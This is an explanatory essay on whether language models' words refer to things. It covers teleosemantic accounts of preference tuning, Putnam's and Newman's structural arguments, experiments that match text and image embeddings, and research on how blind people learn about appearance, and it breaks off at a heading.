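Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but smoke isn't a statement about fire and can't be mistaken. A theory of reference has to explain how an internal state can be mistaken. The most developed answer is teleosemantics (from the Greek *telos*, "purpose"), a family of theories that includes Neander's account of perception. Coelho Mollo and Millière published the final version of their teleosemantic account of language models in February 2026.

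On one account, an internal state must meet two conditions to be about something. It must carry information about that thing, and a process of selection must have kept it because it does. Certain cells in the visual cortex meet both conditions. They fire when there is an edge in view, the brain uses their firing to find objects, and evolution kept them because they did this. In a well-known illusion, people see the edges of a triangle that nobody drew, and some of these cells fire even though there is no edge. This is an error because the cells' function is to signal edges, and they are failing at it in the same sense that a heart fails at its function when it stops pumping blood.

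Coelho Mollo and Millière think that text-only models can meet the first condition, carrying information about the world, through the people who wrote their training text, much as readers who have never been near enriched uranium can have beliefs that carry information about it. Text even reflects some of the world's structure, since people usually describe events in the order they happened.

The second condition is harder because training rewards a model only for predicting the next token, which seems to give it no function other than predicting text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call predicting text the model's proximate function and argue that its internal states can also acquire ultimate functions that involve the world, as a heart contracts to keep blood moving.

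### Selection by judges

Their main argument concerns what happens after a model has learned to predict text. Developers show people pairs of answers to the same question and ask which is better, then train the model to favour the better ones. One way to do this is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model's parameters to make this quantity smaller:

loss = −log σ(β[*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected)])

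Here *r* is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's current probability to its probability before this tuning, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that limits how far the model drifts from its earlier behaviour. Suppose Ana asks whether quinces grow on trees or underground, the judges prefer "on trees", and β is 1. At the start, both values of *r* are 0, so the loss is 0.69. If tuning doubles the probability of "on trees" and halves the probability of "underground", the loss falls to 0.22.

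Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who rank a model's answers only by how true they are. If a state inside the model carries information about where quinces grow, it helps the model give answers the judges prefer, so tuning preserves or strengthens it for that reason. The state then has the function of tracking a fact about quinces. It can have this function even if the model sometimes invents facts, just as a heart with a murmur still has the function of pumping blood. They think tuning for helpfulness also gives states such functions, because advice helps only if it fits the world.

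The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected that tuning is a relatively minor adjustment to an already impressive model, so it would be odd if tuning determined whether the model refers. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive and being about something are separate matters, since simple animals have internal states that are about things. It also doesn't matter that earlier training created most of the model's states. Feathers probably evolved for warmth, and they acquired the function of flight because selection went on preserving them for that new reason.

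A more serious objection is that the formula's only input from outside the model is which answer the judges preferred. If most judges wrongly believed that quinces grow underground, the same procedure would favour "underground". *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, develops this objection, arguing that text prediction produces states that represent which words occur together, and that tuning redirects them towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their judgements of answers. It also argues that understanding doesn't require states directed at the world, so it doesn't conclude that models understand nothing.

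When judges are wrong, a state that tracks their opinions will earn more reward than one that tracks the facts, but much human learning is like this. When Tom corrects Ana, he rewards her for agreeing with him, and if he had confused quinces with medlars, she would have learned his mistake. We still say that her idea is about fruit, not Tom's opinions. One reason may be that his opinions are useful to her only because they are usually right about fruit. The same could be said of judges whom a company chose because they knew the subject, though less convincingly of judges who reward flattery.

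Another reason is that Ana can check by biting into the fruit, whose hardness doesn't depend on what Tom thinks. Some training gives models a similar check. Ma and Narayanan point to models that learn from their own answers after a program has filtered out the bad ones, and the result of running code doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. This is good evidence for selection by something other than approval, but it applies better to code and mathematics than to fruit. How much of a model's vocabulary gets a function in this way depends on how its developers trained it, so two models that chat in the same way might differ.

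### Selection by prediction alone

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more cautious about models that have only learned to predict text. They argue that there are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model that keeps track of the situation can predict many descriptions without memorising each one. Training should therefore favour states that track whatever produced the text.

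The best evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to predict moves from written records of the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. Researchers found internal states that recorded whether each square was empty or held a piece belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. When they altered the state for one square, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

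Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that games are unusual because they have a fixed set of pieces and exact rules about legal moves. Othello is also unusual because the list of moves completely determines the position of the pieces. By contrast, no amount of text settles whether the quince on Tom's table is ripe today. The Othello example shows that prediction can make a model track something its text doesn't mention, but not that it will do so for things the text doesn't determine.

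They also suggest that a function can arise while a model is answering. If a user's message pairs a few colour words with amounts of red, green and blue light, the model can work out the task and give the amounts for "cyan". Whether its answer is right depends on the colour, so the task involves the world, and perhaps the states that carry it out do too. But when the model gives its first answer, nothing has yet selected these states for success. At most, earlier training selected a general ability to pick up tasks from examples.

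### The same machine with a different past

Because Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that function depends on history, they have to accept a strange consequence. If someone set a new model's parameters at random and they happened to match those of a trained and tuned model exactly, the two models would give the same answers to every question. But the accidental model's states would not be about anything, because nothing selected them, and there would be no standard by which any of its outputs were errors. Even a short period of tuning would begin to change this.

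Conceptual role implies the opposite. If meaning lies in how internal states relate to each other, the two models mean the same things, because those relations are identical. Anyone who thinks the accidental model's advice about quinces would be as meaningful as the other's has a reason to prefer conceptual role. But Twin Earth suggests that two speakers can be alike inside and still refer to different things, so the historical view's verdict on the accidental model isn't absurd. Only the historical view also explains why a wrong answer counts as a mistake by the model itself, whereas in Piantadosi and Hill's account, a false belief about quinces is just another part of the role of "quince".

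### Why a camera or a body isn't enough

If selection matters in this way, adding senses to a model needn't add reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on photographs and their captions. CLIP turns images and captions into lists of numbers, and training adjusts these so that each photograph's list is closer to its own caption's list than to the others. This links words to images, but both are still representations, and the training rewards only correct matches. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that such training gives CLIP's states any function beyond matching.

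They seem to be stricter with CLIP than with training on judges' rankings. A caption such as "a quince on a plate" usually belongs with a photograph because the photograph shows a quince on a plate. If rankings by people who know about quinces can give a state the function of tracking quinces, it isn't clear why captions by people looking at quinces can't. Both kinds of training would reward agreement with people's mistakes. So either both can supply the right kind of selection, or the objection about human beliefs applies to both.

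The argument about bodies is more persuasive. In a robot system called SayCan, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me a drink" into small steps, and separate software moves the robot. The designers didn't adjust the language model according to whether the robot succeeded. Even if the robot drops the drink every time, the model doesn't change, so its states gain no new function from the robot body. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree with Harnad, who also thought that connecting a language model to a robot would not ground its vocabulary. They disagree with Ma and Narayanan, who hold that a body always brings grounding.

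Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in their 2026 blog post that when robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics are trained on perception and action together, training keeps some of their states because those states help the robot change the world as intended. Senses and a body can therefore be an excellent source of such selection without being the only one.

The post also raises the possibility that, because a model's history is so unlike ours, its internal states are about things we have no words for. This could be a problem for the theory. Suppose the state behind the model's word "quince" has the function of tracking fruit that recipe writers tell people to cook. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that outputs get their meaning from the internal states that produce them, so when the model writes "quince", it might not be talking about quinces. An externalist would say that the word refers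 to quinces anyway, as it does for a child who has the wrong idea of them.

### Reference as a profile

Rhee accepts most of this argument but thinks it treats reference too much as a link between one word and one thing. On hearing "Paris", one person thinks of the Louvre, another of a childhood trip and a third of a map. They can still talk about the same city, because they can tell it from others, accept corrections and recognise when the conversation returns to it. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities a referential profile. People build theirs from perception, memory and feeling as well as from what others tell them. A model could have only a derivative kind, taken from text.

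Most of Rhee's paper explains how such a profile could exist in a machine that works only with numbers. Suppose that a model reads "Paris is the capital of" and gives the next word a probability of 0.6 for "France", 0.3 for "Texas" and 0.1 for "Germany". The text continues with "France". Each word has a score, and the standard training rule changes each score in proportion to the actual outcome (1 for the word that came, 0 for the others) minus the probability:

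| Next word | Probability | Outcome | Change in score is proportional to |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.6 | 1 | +0.4 |
| Texas | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Germany | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

A sentence about Paris, Texas, would raise the score of "Texas" and lower that of "France". Over many sentences, the model learns to process "Paris" differently depending on the words around it, as it does with "bat". The fact that Paris is in France is spread over many parameters, each of which determines how much one number in the calculation affects another.

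Rhee supports this with experiments in which researchers changed a model's internal states. Anthropic found a pattern of activity in its model Claude 3 Sonnet associated with the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it shifted the model's answers towards the bridge. Other researchers found individual units that contributed to a model's answers about facts such as the capital of France, however the question was worded. Rhee takes these results as indirect evidence that models organise text around things and facts, not only around strings of words.

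A profile can't by itself determine what a word refers to, because it may fit something else better, as Luke's mistake about Peano showed. The experiments don't settle what a pattern refers to either, because amplifying a pattern that stood only for the phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and the words that usually accompany it might have the same effect. Rhee answers, as Mandelkern and Linzen do, that people had already used those words to refer to the bridge. On this account, the profile explains how a model keeps the two cities called Paris apart, but the word's history connects it to either city.

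## Whether the structure of language determines what its words are about

Suppose a text-only model had learned the relations among words so well that it could tell whether any English sentence was true or false. If a word's meaning is its conceptual role, it is hard to see what more the model would need. Putnam argued that even this would not settle what the words refer to. *Realism and Reason* (1977) gives an early version of his argument, and *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) gives the simplest.

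### Shuffling three objects

Imagine a world that contains only a cat, a dog and a quince, in which the dog chases the cat. A tiny language for this world has the words "cat", "dog" and "chases", along with "not", "and", "or", "something" and "everything". Now replace the cat with the dog, the dog with the quince, and the quince with the cat. Nothing moves in the world itself, but the words get new referents:

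| Word | Ordinary reading | Shuffled reading |
|---|---|---|
| cat | the cat | the dog |
| dog | the dog | the quince |
| chases | the dog and the cat, in that order | the quince and the dog, in that order |

"A dog chases a cat" is still true on the shuffled reading, because the quince falls under "dog", the dog falls under "cat", and "chases" applies to the quince and the dog, in that order. It doesn't matter that quinces don't chase dogs, because on this reading "chases" is a word for that one pair and has nothing to do with chasing. "A cat chases a dog" is false on both readings. "Something is neither a cat nor a dog" is true on both, because of the quince on the ordinary reading and the cat on the shuffled one.

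To prove this for every sentence, write π(x) for the object that replaces x, so that π(cat) is the dog.

1. We built the shuffled reading so that x falls under "cat" on the ordinary reading exactly when π(x) falls under "cat" on the shuffled one. The same goes for "dog", and for the pairs that fall under "chases".
2. The truth of a sentence with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth of its parts. If the parts keep their truth values, so does the whole.
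3. If "something is a cat" is true on the ordinary reading, some x falls under "cat". Then π(x) falls under "cat" on the shuffled reading, so the sentence is true there too. Each object replaces exactly one object, so the same reasoning works in reverse. "Everything is a cat" means that nothing fails to be a cat, so it keeps its truth value as well.
4. The language has no other way of making sentences, so every sentence keeps its truth value.

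The proof doesn't depend on there being three objects, or on this particular replacement. Quine's translator had to reinterpret "same" as well as "gavagai", but Putnam's shuffle leaves the interpretation of "same" unchanged because it never replaces two different objects with a single one.

One could reply that the readings agree only about the world as it happens to be, and that a word's meaning also covers situations that never arise. Putnam therefore constructed two words, "cat*" and "mat*", whose referents vary with the situation:

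| Situation | "cat*" refers to | "mat*" refers to | "A cat* is on a mat*" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees | true |
| A cat is on a mat and no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats | true |
| No cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks | false |

"A cat is on a mat" has the same truth value under both interpretations in every row. So someone who knew the sentence's truth value in every possible situation still could not tell from this whether "cat" meant cats or cats*.

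PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* points out that Putnam did not accept that reference is so unsettled. He was attacking metaphysical realism, roughly the view that there is one correct way for words to correspond to a world that exists independently of us. Azzouni notes that Putnam always began with two sorts of constraint on reference. Theoretical constraints are sentences that must come out true, and operational constraints tie sentences to observation, so that people accept "There's a cat here" when they see one. Both concern whole sentences, and a shuffle preserves their truth. If Ana learned from perception only which sentences to accept, seeing cats would do no more than reading to fix what "cat" refers to.

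### A structure that anything can have

In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman made a related objection to Russell, who by then held that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. On this view, we know that there are things related in a certain pattern, but not what the things or the relations are. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) identifies Russell's view as the start of structural realism.

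Newman replied that this is almost no knowledge at all. Suppose we claim that there are three things and a relation that holds only between the first and the second. In mathematics, a relation is just a set of ordered pairs. If the three things are a saucepan, the moon and Tom's left shoe, the set containing only the pair (saucepan, moon) fits the claim. Any other three things would work as well, so the claim is true if the world contains at least three things, whatever they are like. The same problem arises for more complicated patterns, because with enough objects we can always label them and list the pairs we need. Russell wrote back and conceded the point.

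This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that a text-only model's "quince" refers to quinces purely because of its place in a pattern, since any pattern can be found in any large enough collection of objects. But Newman and Putnam both allow any collection of things to be a word's referent and any list of pairs to be a relation.

### Is a theory of reference just more theory?

Externalists reply to Putnam that the shuffled reading is wrong because cats, not dogs, are causally connected to our use of "cat". Putnam responded that this is "just more theory". If we add "Cats cause people to say 'cat'" to the sentences that must come out true, we can shuffle the referent of "cause" along with the rest, and the new sentence is true on the shuffled reading too.

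The philosopher David Lewis replied in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that this misunderstands the condition. An externalist requires that the referent of "cat" really be causally connected to our use of the word, not just that the sentence about causes come out true on some reading. Dogs aren't connected to the word in the right way. Similarly, a tenant can't satisfy a landlord by reinterpreting "paid" until "I have paid the rent" is true. Putnam could ask what makes "causally connected" refer to causal connection when an externalist states the condition, but the condition can hold whether or not anyone states it.

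Lewis also proposed that some classes of things are more natural than others, and that natural classes are more eligible to be referents. Cats form a fairly natural class, whereas cats*, which are cherries in some situations and cats in others, do not. On his view, the correct reading must fit how people use their words and assign those words reasonably natural referents. Philosophers often call this reference magnetism, as if natural classes attracted words. Van Fraassen, in *Putnam's Paradox* (1997), calls the position "anti-nominalism" because anyone who holds it must accept that classes are real, and that some are natural and others arbitrary.

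Eligibility deals well with the shuffle of three objects. Being a dog is as natural as being a cat, so the new referent of "cat" is acceptable on its own. But "chases" now stands for a bare list of pairs, which is much less natural than the relation of chasing. Eligibility rules out Newman's saucepan and moon for the same reason.

Eligibility does less well when the rival referents are equally natural. H2O is no more natural than XYZ, so eligibility can't explain why Ana and her twin on Twin Earth refer to different liquids. It also can't determine which of two brothers is called Peter. Settling those cases seems to require facts about the word's history, or somebody pointing to the referent.

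How eligible something is to be a word's referent does not depend on the senses. If Lewis is right, a text-only model's words could have definite referents, as long as its use of them fitted quinces and cats better than any equally natural alternative. But the model still could not check its use of "quince" against an actual quince.

### What a secure pointing adds

Suppose five animals live in a yard and we know that their names are Ash, Bo, Cleo, Dot and Eli, but not which is which. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to match the names to the animals. If the owner points to one animal and says "Ash", 24 remain. Pointing out Bo leaves 6, Cleo leaves 2, and Dot leaves 1, because Eli must be the remaining animal. This assumes we know that the owner is naming the individual animal each time, and not its colour or kind.

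Pointing can do this because it connects a word directly to a thing, rather than adding another sentence that must be true. A reading on which "Ash" names an animal other than the one pointed at would get that connection wrong.

Relations can do part of the same work. Suppose we also have some sentences about the animals and can watch what they do:

| What the sentences describe | Assignments that fit | Secure pointings needed |
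|---|---|---|
| Every animal chases every other | 120 | 4 |
| Ash chases the other four, who chase nobody | 24 | 3 |
| Each plays with two others, forming a ring | 10 | 2 |
| Each chases the next, forming a ring | 5 | 1 |
| Each chases the next in a line, from Ash to Eli | 1 | 0 |

The middle column gives the number of ways to rearrange the names that keep every sentence true. A ring of chasing animals looks the same from each of its five places, so somebody has to point to one of the animals. In a line, each animal is a different distance from the front, so the pattern alone identifies them all.

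This works only if we know which visible relation "chases" refers to. If "chases" might mean "runs away from", the line also fits in reverse, so two assignments fit. If it might mean any relation, Newman's objection applies again and all 120 assignments fit, because for each one we can choose a set of pairs for "chases" that makes the sentences true.

### Matching words to pictures

Similarity can take the place of chasing. A language model's embeddings record how alike the uses of two words are, and an image model's embeddings record how alike two things look. If cats and dogs are alike in both, while quinces are like neither, a program might work out which word goes with which pictures. Here is an example with invented numbers:

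| Words | Similarity in text | Pictures | Similarity in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 0.8 | A, B | 0.6 |
| dog, quince | 0.3 | B, C | 0.25 |
| cat, quince | 0.1 | A, C | 0.2 |

The numbers differ, but their order matches if A shows cats, B dogs and C quinces. If we swap "cat" and "dog", the second and third rows no longer agree. The choice between these two assignments depends on the small gap between 0.2 and 0.25, so a little noise could reverse it.

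Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, tested whether real data contain enough of this structure. Their word embeddings came from 840 billion tokens of web text, and their image embeddings from about 9 million labelled photographs. They scored each mapping between words and images by how closely the word similarities and image similarities agreed in rank order. Then they sampled thousands of mappings, from wholly wrong to nearly right, and checked whether the more accurate ones scored higher. The correlation between accuracy and score was 0.16 with 10 concepts, 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300.

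So the problem gets easier as the vocabulary grows, whereas with pointing, each new word is one more to teach. In *Systems alignment in concept learning*, Aho, Love and Roads contrast this kind of learning with the standard picture, in which a caregiver points to a dog and says "dog". Roads and Love also found that mixing up similar things lowered the score less. Swapping two fruits lowered it by 0.16 per cent on average, and swapping a fruit with something like a violin lowered it by 1.31 per cent.

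They knew the right answers throughout. They showed that correct mappings score well, but not how a learner could find one among so many. With few concepts, some wrong mappings scored higher than the right one. The main image embeddings also recorded which labels appeared together on photographs, so language had already helped to shape them. The match was still fairly good when they used embeddings computed from the pixels instead.

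Networks that perform equally well can differ in how reliably their connections identify what their units stand for. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (Lässig, 2025) showed this with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Lässig hid which output unit stood for which digit, then tried to identify the units from the similarities among their connections. With two units he could only guess, because there is only one similarity between them. With all ten, he compared the scrambled network with an average of five networks whose labels he knew. This identified every unit in networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, but only 38 per cent in networks trained without it, although both kinds recognised digits equally well.

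### Few pointings, or none

According to Xie and Alanwar, the computer scientist Anders Søgaard argues that reference is probably learnable from raw text, because the more indirect patterns in how words occur together are stable across languages and across text and images. Søgaard also worked on the most direct test, *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2023). The researchers averaged a vision model's embeddings of many photographs of each thing, and a language model's embeddings of its name in many Wikipedia sentences. They used 70 per cent of these pairs to find the rotation that best mapped the picture embeddings onto the word embeddings. They then applied the rotation to the remaining picture embeddings and, for each one, looked for the nearest of 79,059 words and phrases.

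With the best pair of models, the right name was among the nearest 100 candidates for 64 per cent of things, against less than 1 per cent by chance, and it was the nearest for about one in 20. Larger language models did better, and 297 training pairs were enough to beat chance clearly. Pictures of a royal palm landed near "royal palm" and "coconut palm", but also near "palazzo" and "palatinate", which resemble "palm" only in spelling, so the language model's embeddings evidently reflect spelling as well as what words are about.

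Li and colleagues also tried to find the mapping without any pairs, using methods that work between two human languages. All of them failed.

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, succeeded on small sets of classes. For each class, they averaged the embeddings of its photographs and, separately, those of several phrases naming it. They then searched for the one-to-one matching of image averages to phrase averages that made the distances within each set agree best. Ten classes allow 3,628,800 matchings. With the image model DINOv2, which was trained only on images, the best matching was 80 per cent correct on one set of ten classes and 100 per cent correct on another. Guessing would average 10 per cent.

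Accuracy fell as the sets grew. For sets of more than ten, the researchers also picked out classes whose word and image distances already agreed well, which required knowing the correct matching. In another experiment, a program sorted unlabelled photographs into ten groups, then matched the groups to names, labelling at most 51 per cent of the photographs correctly.

In October 2026 Zhao, Fiorucci and Ballan (2026), in *RankAlign*, improved on this by replacing each similarity with its rank, so that only the order counts, as in the invented example above. They proved that if all the similarities within a set of three or more differ, and come in the same order in text and pictures, the correct matching is the unique best one. In the terms of the yard, the pattern is then as good as a line, and nobody has to point. On a standard set of photographs, with the same search program for both methods,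 they got these results:

| Classes | Schnaus and colleagues' method | Zhao and colleagues' method | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 77% | 98% | 2% |
| 70 | 42% | 91% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 15% | 79% | 1% |

These figures come from CLIP, an image model trained on captioned photographs, which amounts to a great many acts of pointing. In the wider comparison of image models, accuracy with 100 classes was roughly 30 to 60 per cent. The method also needs someone to sort the pictures into classes beforehand and supply a list of the names that belong to those classes.

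The agreement between words and pictures is still partial. Researchers often explain the agreement by the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Minyoung Huh and colleagues, 2024), which holds that capable networks trained on different kinds of data come to represent the world in similar ways. For each of 1,024 captioned photographs, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared the ten nearest photographs with the ten captions nearest to its caption. For the best pairs of separately trained vision and language models, slightly over 30 per cent of these neighbours matched, against 1 per cent by chance. Two vision models, or two language models, shared about half. More capable language models agreed more closely with vision models when the captions were clean and informative, but this trend was much weaker when they were short and noisy.

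A few pairs can settle much of what the pattern leaves open. *SOTAlign* (Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) used a small number of image-text pairs to find a rough mapping, then refined it with large amounts of unpaired images and text. *Platonic Reasoning* (November 2026) describes a system that connects a model of another kind of data, such as physical simulations, to a model trained on unpaired text about the same subject. It needs only ten pairs, which fix a single linear map between the two models. A language model then answers questions about simulations it has no other access to. The system scored 66.2, while leading vision-language models fine-tuned on the same ten pairs scored 51.3.

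### Who has both structures?

In each of these experiments, the researchers had both the text side and the picture side, and they ran the program that compared them. *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* (Quigley and Maynard, 2026) proposes that if evaluators supply the method for interpreting a system's states as being about something, that method is part of their measuring equipment, not part of the system. By this rule, Li and colleagues' rotation shows that the language model's embeddings have a useful pattern, but the model can't use the rotation and has no pictures to apply it to.

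Li and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from a second thought experiment by Bender and Koller, in which a system trains on English text and a large collection of unlabelled photographs. Bender and Koller expected that it could not answer a question about a new photograph, such as how many dogs in it are jumping. Li and colleagues reply that this argument fails if the system could match the text to the photographs with little or no help. The later results support them for common, easily pictured things, though naming a dog is much simpler than counting the dogs that are jumping. Their reply does not extend to a text-only model, which would have nothing to match its words against.

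The octopus on the cable does have a second structure, made up of what it has seen in the sea, but that structure covers different things from the words. The matching programs are all built on the assumption that the words and the pictures cover the same things, and they return the best matching they find even when no good one exists. An octopus that ran such a program might pair "coconut" with some round thing on the sea floor.

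A prompt can also give a model the second structure. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tried this in 2022 with GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had trained only on text. They drew small grids in typed characters, used a few of them to show what "left" meant, and tested whether the model could apply "right". They did the same with colour names and numerical colour codes. The smaller models struggled, but the largest could use the words it had examples for and, in several cases, related words it had none for. This was early evidence that a few anchored examples can fix the meanings of many words. However, the grids and colour codes were also text, so the experiment connected words to other symbols. People had to supply the connection between those symbols and actual directions or colours.

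A single structure could be said to represent whatever in the world has the same pattern, as a map represents a city because distances on paper match distances on the ground. Newman's objection shows that such matches are too easy to find. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) therefore assumes a version of the theory in which the system must also exploit the match, as a walker uses a map to get somewhere. Othello-GPT meets this condition for its internal board. Whether a text-only model meets it for quinces is much the same question as whether the model's states have the function of tracking quinces.

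Text has another limit, which concerns particular occasions more than words. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, call the speaker's intended meaning M, the utterance U and the context C. They divide the uncertainty about M that remains after someone hears U into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first part remains even when the hearer knows the context, while knowing the context would remove the second. They prove that this total limits how often anyone can recover M from U alone, even after learning from any amount of text. Suppose Tom says "that one's ripe" and his words leave four fruits equally likely. Then nobody can pick the right one more than a quarter of the time without seeing where he is looking. The result applies equally to a person reading a transcript, and it doesn't show that "ripe" or "quince"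 lacks a referent.

Ana has both structures, since she has learned English and has also seen cats, dogs and fruit. But if matching the two structures were all that fixed reference, Putnam could shuffle her mental images along with her words, so that both "cat" and her image of a cat were about dogs. Her images are about cats because cats cause them, and the image models in these experiments likewise depend on cameras that responded to actual things. Matching words to pictures gives the words only the connection to the world that the pictures already have. If the text-only model's words inherit their reference from the people who wrote the text, the shuffle doesn't threaten that reference, because those people were talking about cats. The model still can't find the cat without a second structure.

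## What people and models know about things they have never perceived

People born blind cannot match words to pictures, but they can still find a cat by sound or touch. They also talk about colours and clouds, which nobody can hear or feel. Comparing them with sighted people is therefore one way to find out how much a word's meaning depends on having perceived what it stands for.

John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He reasoned that a blind person who had heard that marigolds are yellow could repeat the sentence and still believe that "yellow" was a word for how marigolds feel.

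### Looking with the hands

In *The Meaning of Vision-Related Terms to a Blind Child* (1984), Landau and Gleitman compared a blind three-year-old with four blindfolded sighted children of the same age. When asked to touch a table, all the children tapped or banged it. When asked to look at it, the sighted children turned their covered eyes towards it, while the blind child kept her head still and ran her hands all over the table. When told to touch the table but not look at it, she banged it. When then told that she could look, she explored its surfaces.

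Landau and Gleitman concluded that for all the children, "look" meant to explore with whichever sense you mainly use to find out about objects. *A blind child's meaning for look* reports the same result from repeating the experiment with a blind three-year-old boy.

The girl also knew that other people look at things differently than she did. She put an object in her mother's hand when she heard "Let mommy touch", but usually held it up at a distance when she heard "Let mommy see". She turned round to let her mother see the back of her trousers. When someone told her to stop her mother from seeing an object, she put her own body in the way. So by the age of three she knew that sight works at a distance and in a direction, and that solid things block it.

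To find out how the child had learned this, Landau and Gleitman studied 15 hours of video of her with her mother. As they expected, the mother said "look" and "see" when something was within the child's reach, but she also used almost every other common verb at such times. The sentences she used each verb in were more informative. She said "Let's see if Granny's home" and "Look what Barbara brought", but never "Let's put if Granny's home". She said that someone gave a book to Mary, but not that someone saw a book to Mary. Together, the sentence patterns and the presence or absence of a nearby object were enough to tell every common verb from every other.

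A text-only model has plenty of sentence patterns to learn from. But the child could also handle objects, and Landau and Gleitman argue that she needed both kinds of evidence.

### Pointing by touch

Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing to an illness at nineteen months. In *The Story of My Life* (1903), she describes how her teacher, Anne Sullivan, began spelling words into her hand when Keller was six. Keller learned to spell several of them back, but thought of it as a game and did not know that words existed. She also kept confusing "mug" with "water". This confusion is an everyday case of the qua problem, since handing a child a mug of water presents both the mug and the water at once.

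Sullivan then took her to a pump, held one of her hands under the stream and spelled "water" into the other. Keller realised that the word was a name for the cool thing flowing over her hand, and soon that everything had a name. Sullivan had pointed without using sight or sound. By leaving out the mug, she also removed the rival interpretation, much as Tom did when he called the apple something else.

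But Keller had learned the word "water" before her illness, and she kept making a sound for it until she learned to spell it. She had also invented gestures for things she wanted. So Sullivan may have been giving her a new form for a word she already had. Her case shows that ostensive definition can work through touch, but it doesn't show that an example can teach a first word to someone with no idea of what words are for.

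### What blind adults know about animals

Blind people rarely get near enough to many wild animals to learn about them by touch. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 adults who were blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles, first by one feature and then by another. The researchers measured how similar the two groups' piles were, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). They also asked the sighted participants to describe their piles, and gave a feature a higher score if the descriptions used few words and mostly the same ones.

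| Feature | Agreement between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind participants knew less about colour than about other aspects of appearance. When sorting animals by colour, the sighted group consistently put polar bears with swans and pigs with flamingos, and no blind participant's piles were like theirs. This suggests that blind people don't learn about appearance mainly by remembering what sighted people tell them, because colour is the easiest aspect to describe and they would then be expected to do best on it.

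Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a crow is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers, but not that it is black. The blind participants' mistakes fit this explanation. Half of them said that hippos have fur, and 30 per cent said that elephants do, as most land mammals do. When asked whether a parrot, a giraffe or an ostrich had the most different shape, most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird, while most sighted people chose the parrot. Inference worked better than sight for sharks. Most blind participants said that sharks have scales, while three-quarters of the sighted ones said skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

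Locke could explain the table differently. He held that a blind person could learn the shape of a statue from a description, because they know shapes through touch, but could not learn its colour. Kim and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out, but they point out that blind people do learn a good deal about colour. Blind adults know that red is more like orange than like blue. Landau and Gleitman studied a blind four-year-old called Kelli, who knew that only physical things have colours and that only eyes can detect them.

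### Did they get it from language?

Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan, in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, replied that language might contain more information about appearance than people explicitly state. They used programs that learn embeddings by predicting which words occur near each other, and measured how close "shark" was to words such as "skin" and "feathers". The distances between animal words partly matched how blind and sighted people had sorted the animals, though they contained much less information about colour than about shape. For verbs such as "twinkle" and "flare", the embeddings correlated with similarity judgements at 0.59 for sighted people and 0.63 for blind people. The two groups' judgements correlated with each other at 0.90.

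Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Reply to Lewis et al*, agreed that language is probably a key source, but doubted that anyone learns that lions have fur by tracking how often "lion" and "fur" appear in the same contexts. The embeddings also led to errors that no person made, such as giving goldfish feathers. That is a fair objection to those programs, which were simple even in 2019, but current models don't make such mistakes.

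A third letter questioned the original study's assumption that if something is easy to describe, it is easy to learn from language. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for places where a colour was mentioned with one of the study's 30 animals. Only a quarter of these mentions gave the animal's typical colour. For 23 of the animals, the colour mentioned most often was not the typical one, as with "white elephant". People seldom mention what everyone can see, so colour may be hard to learn from conversation, and blind people could be relying on descriptions after all. Ostarek and colleagues add that people have to learn what kind of animal something is before they can infer anything from its kind, and that they probably learn this from language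 too.

This last point seems right, and it makes the two explanations hard to separate. Both sides now accept that blind people learn a great deal about appearance through words, but they disagree about how much of this knowledge each person works out for themselves.

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have, which blind people are unlikely to have heard anyone describe. Half the objects were things meant to be colourful, such as a book of fairy tales, and half were things like an instruction manual. On average, a blind participant's answers correlated at 0.59 with the combined answers of a sighted group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted participants. The blind participants often reasoned from the maker's purpose.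 One explained that fairy-tale books are for children, and that colours attract a child's attention.

### Blind toddlers' first words

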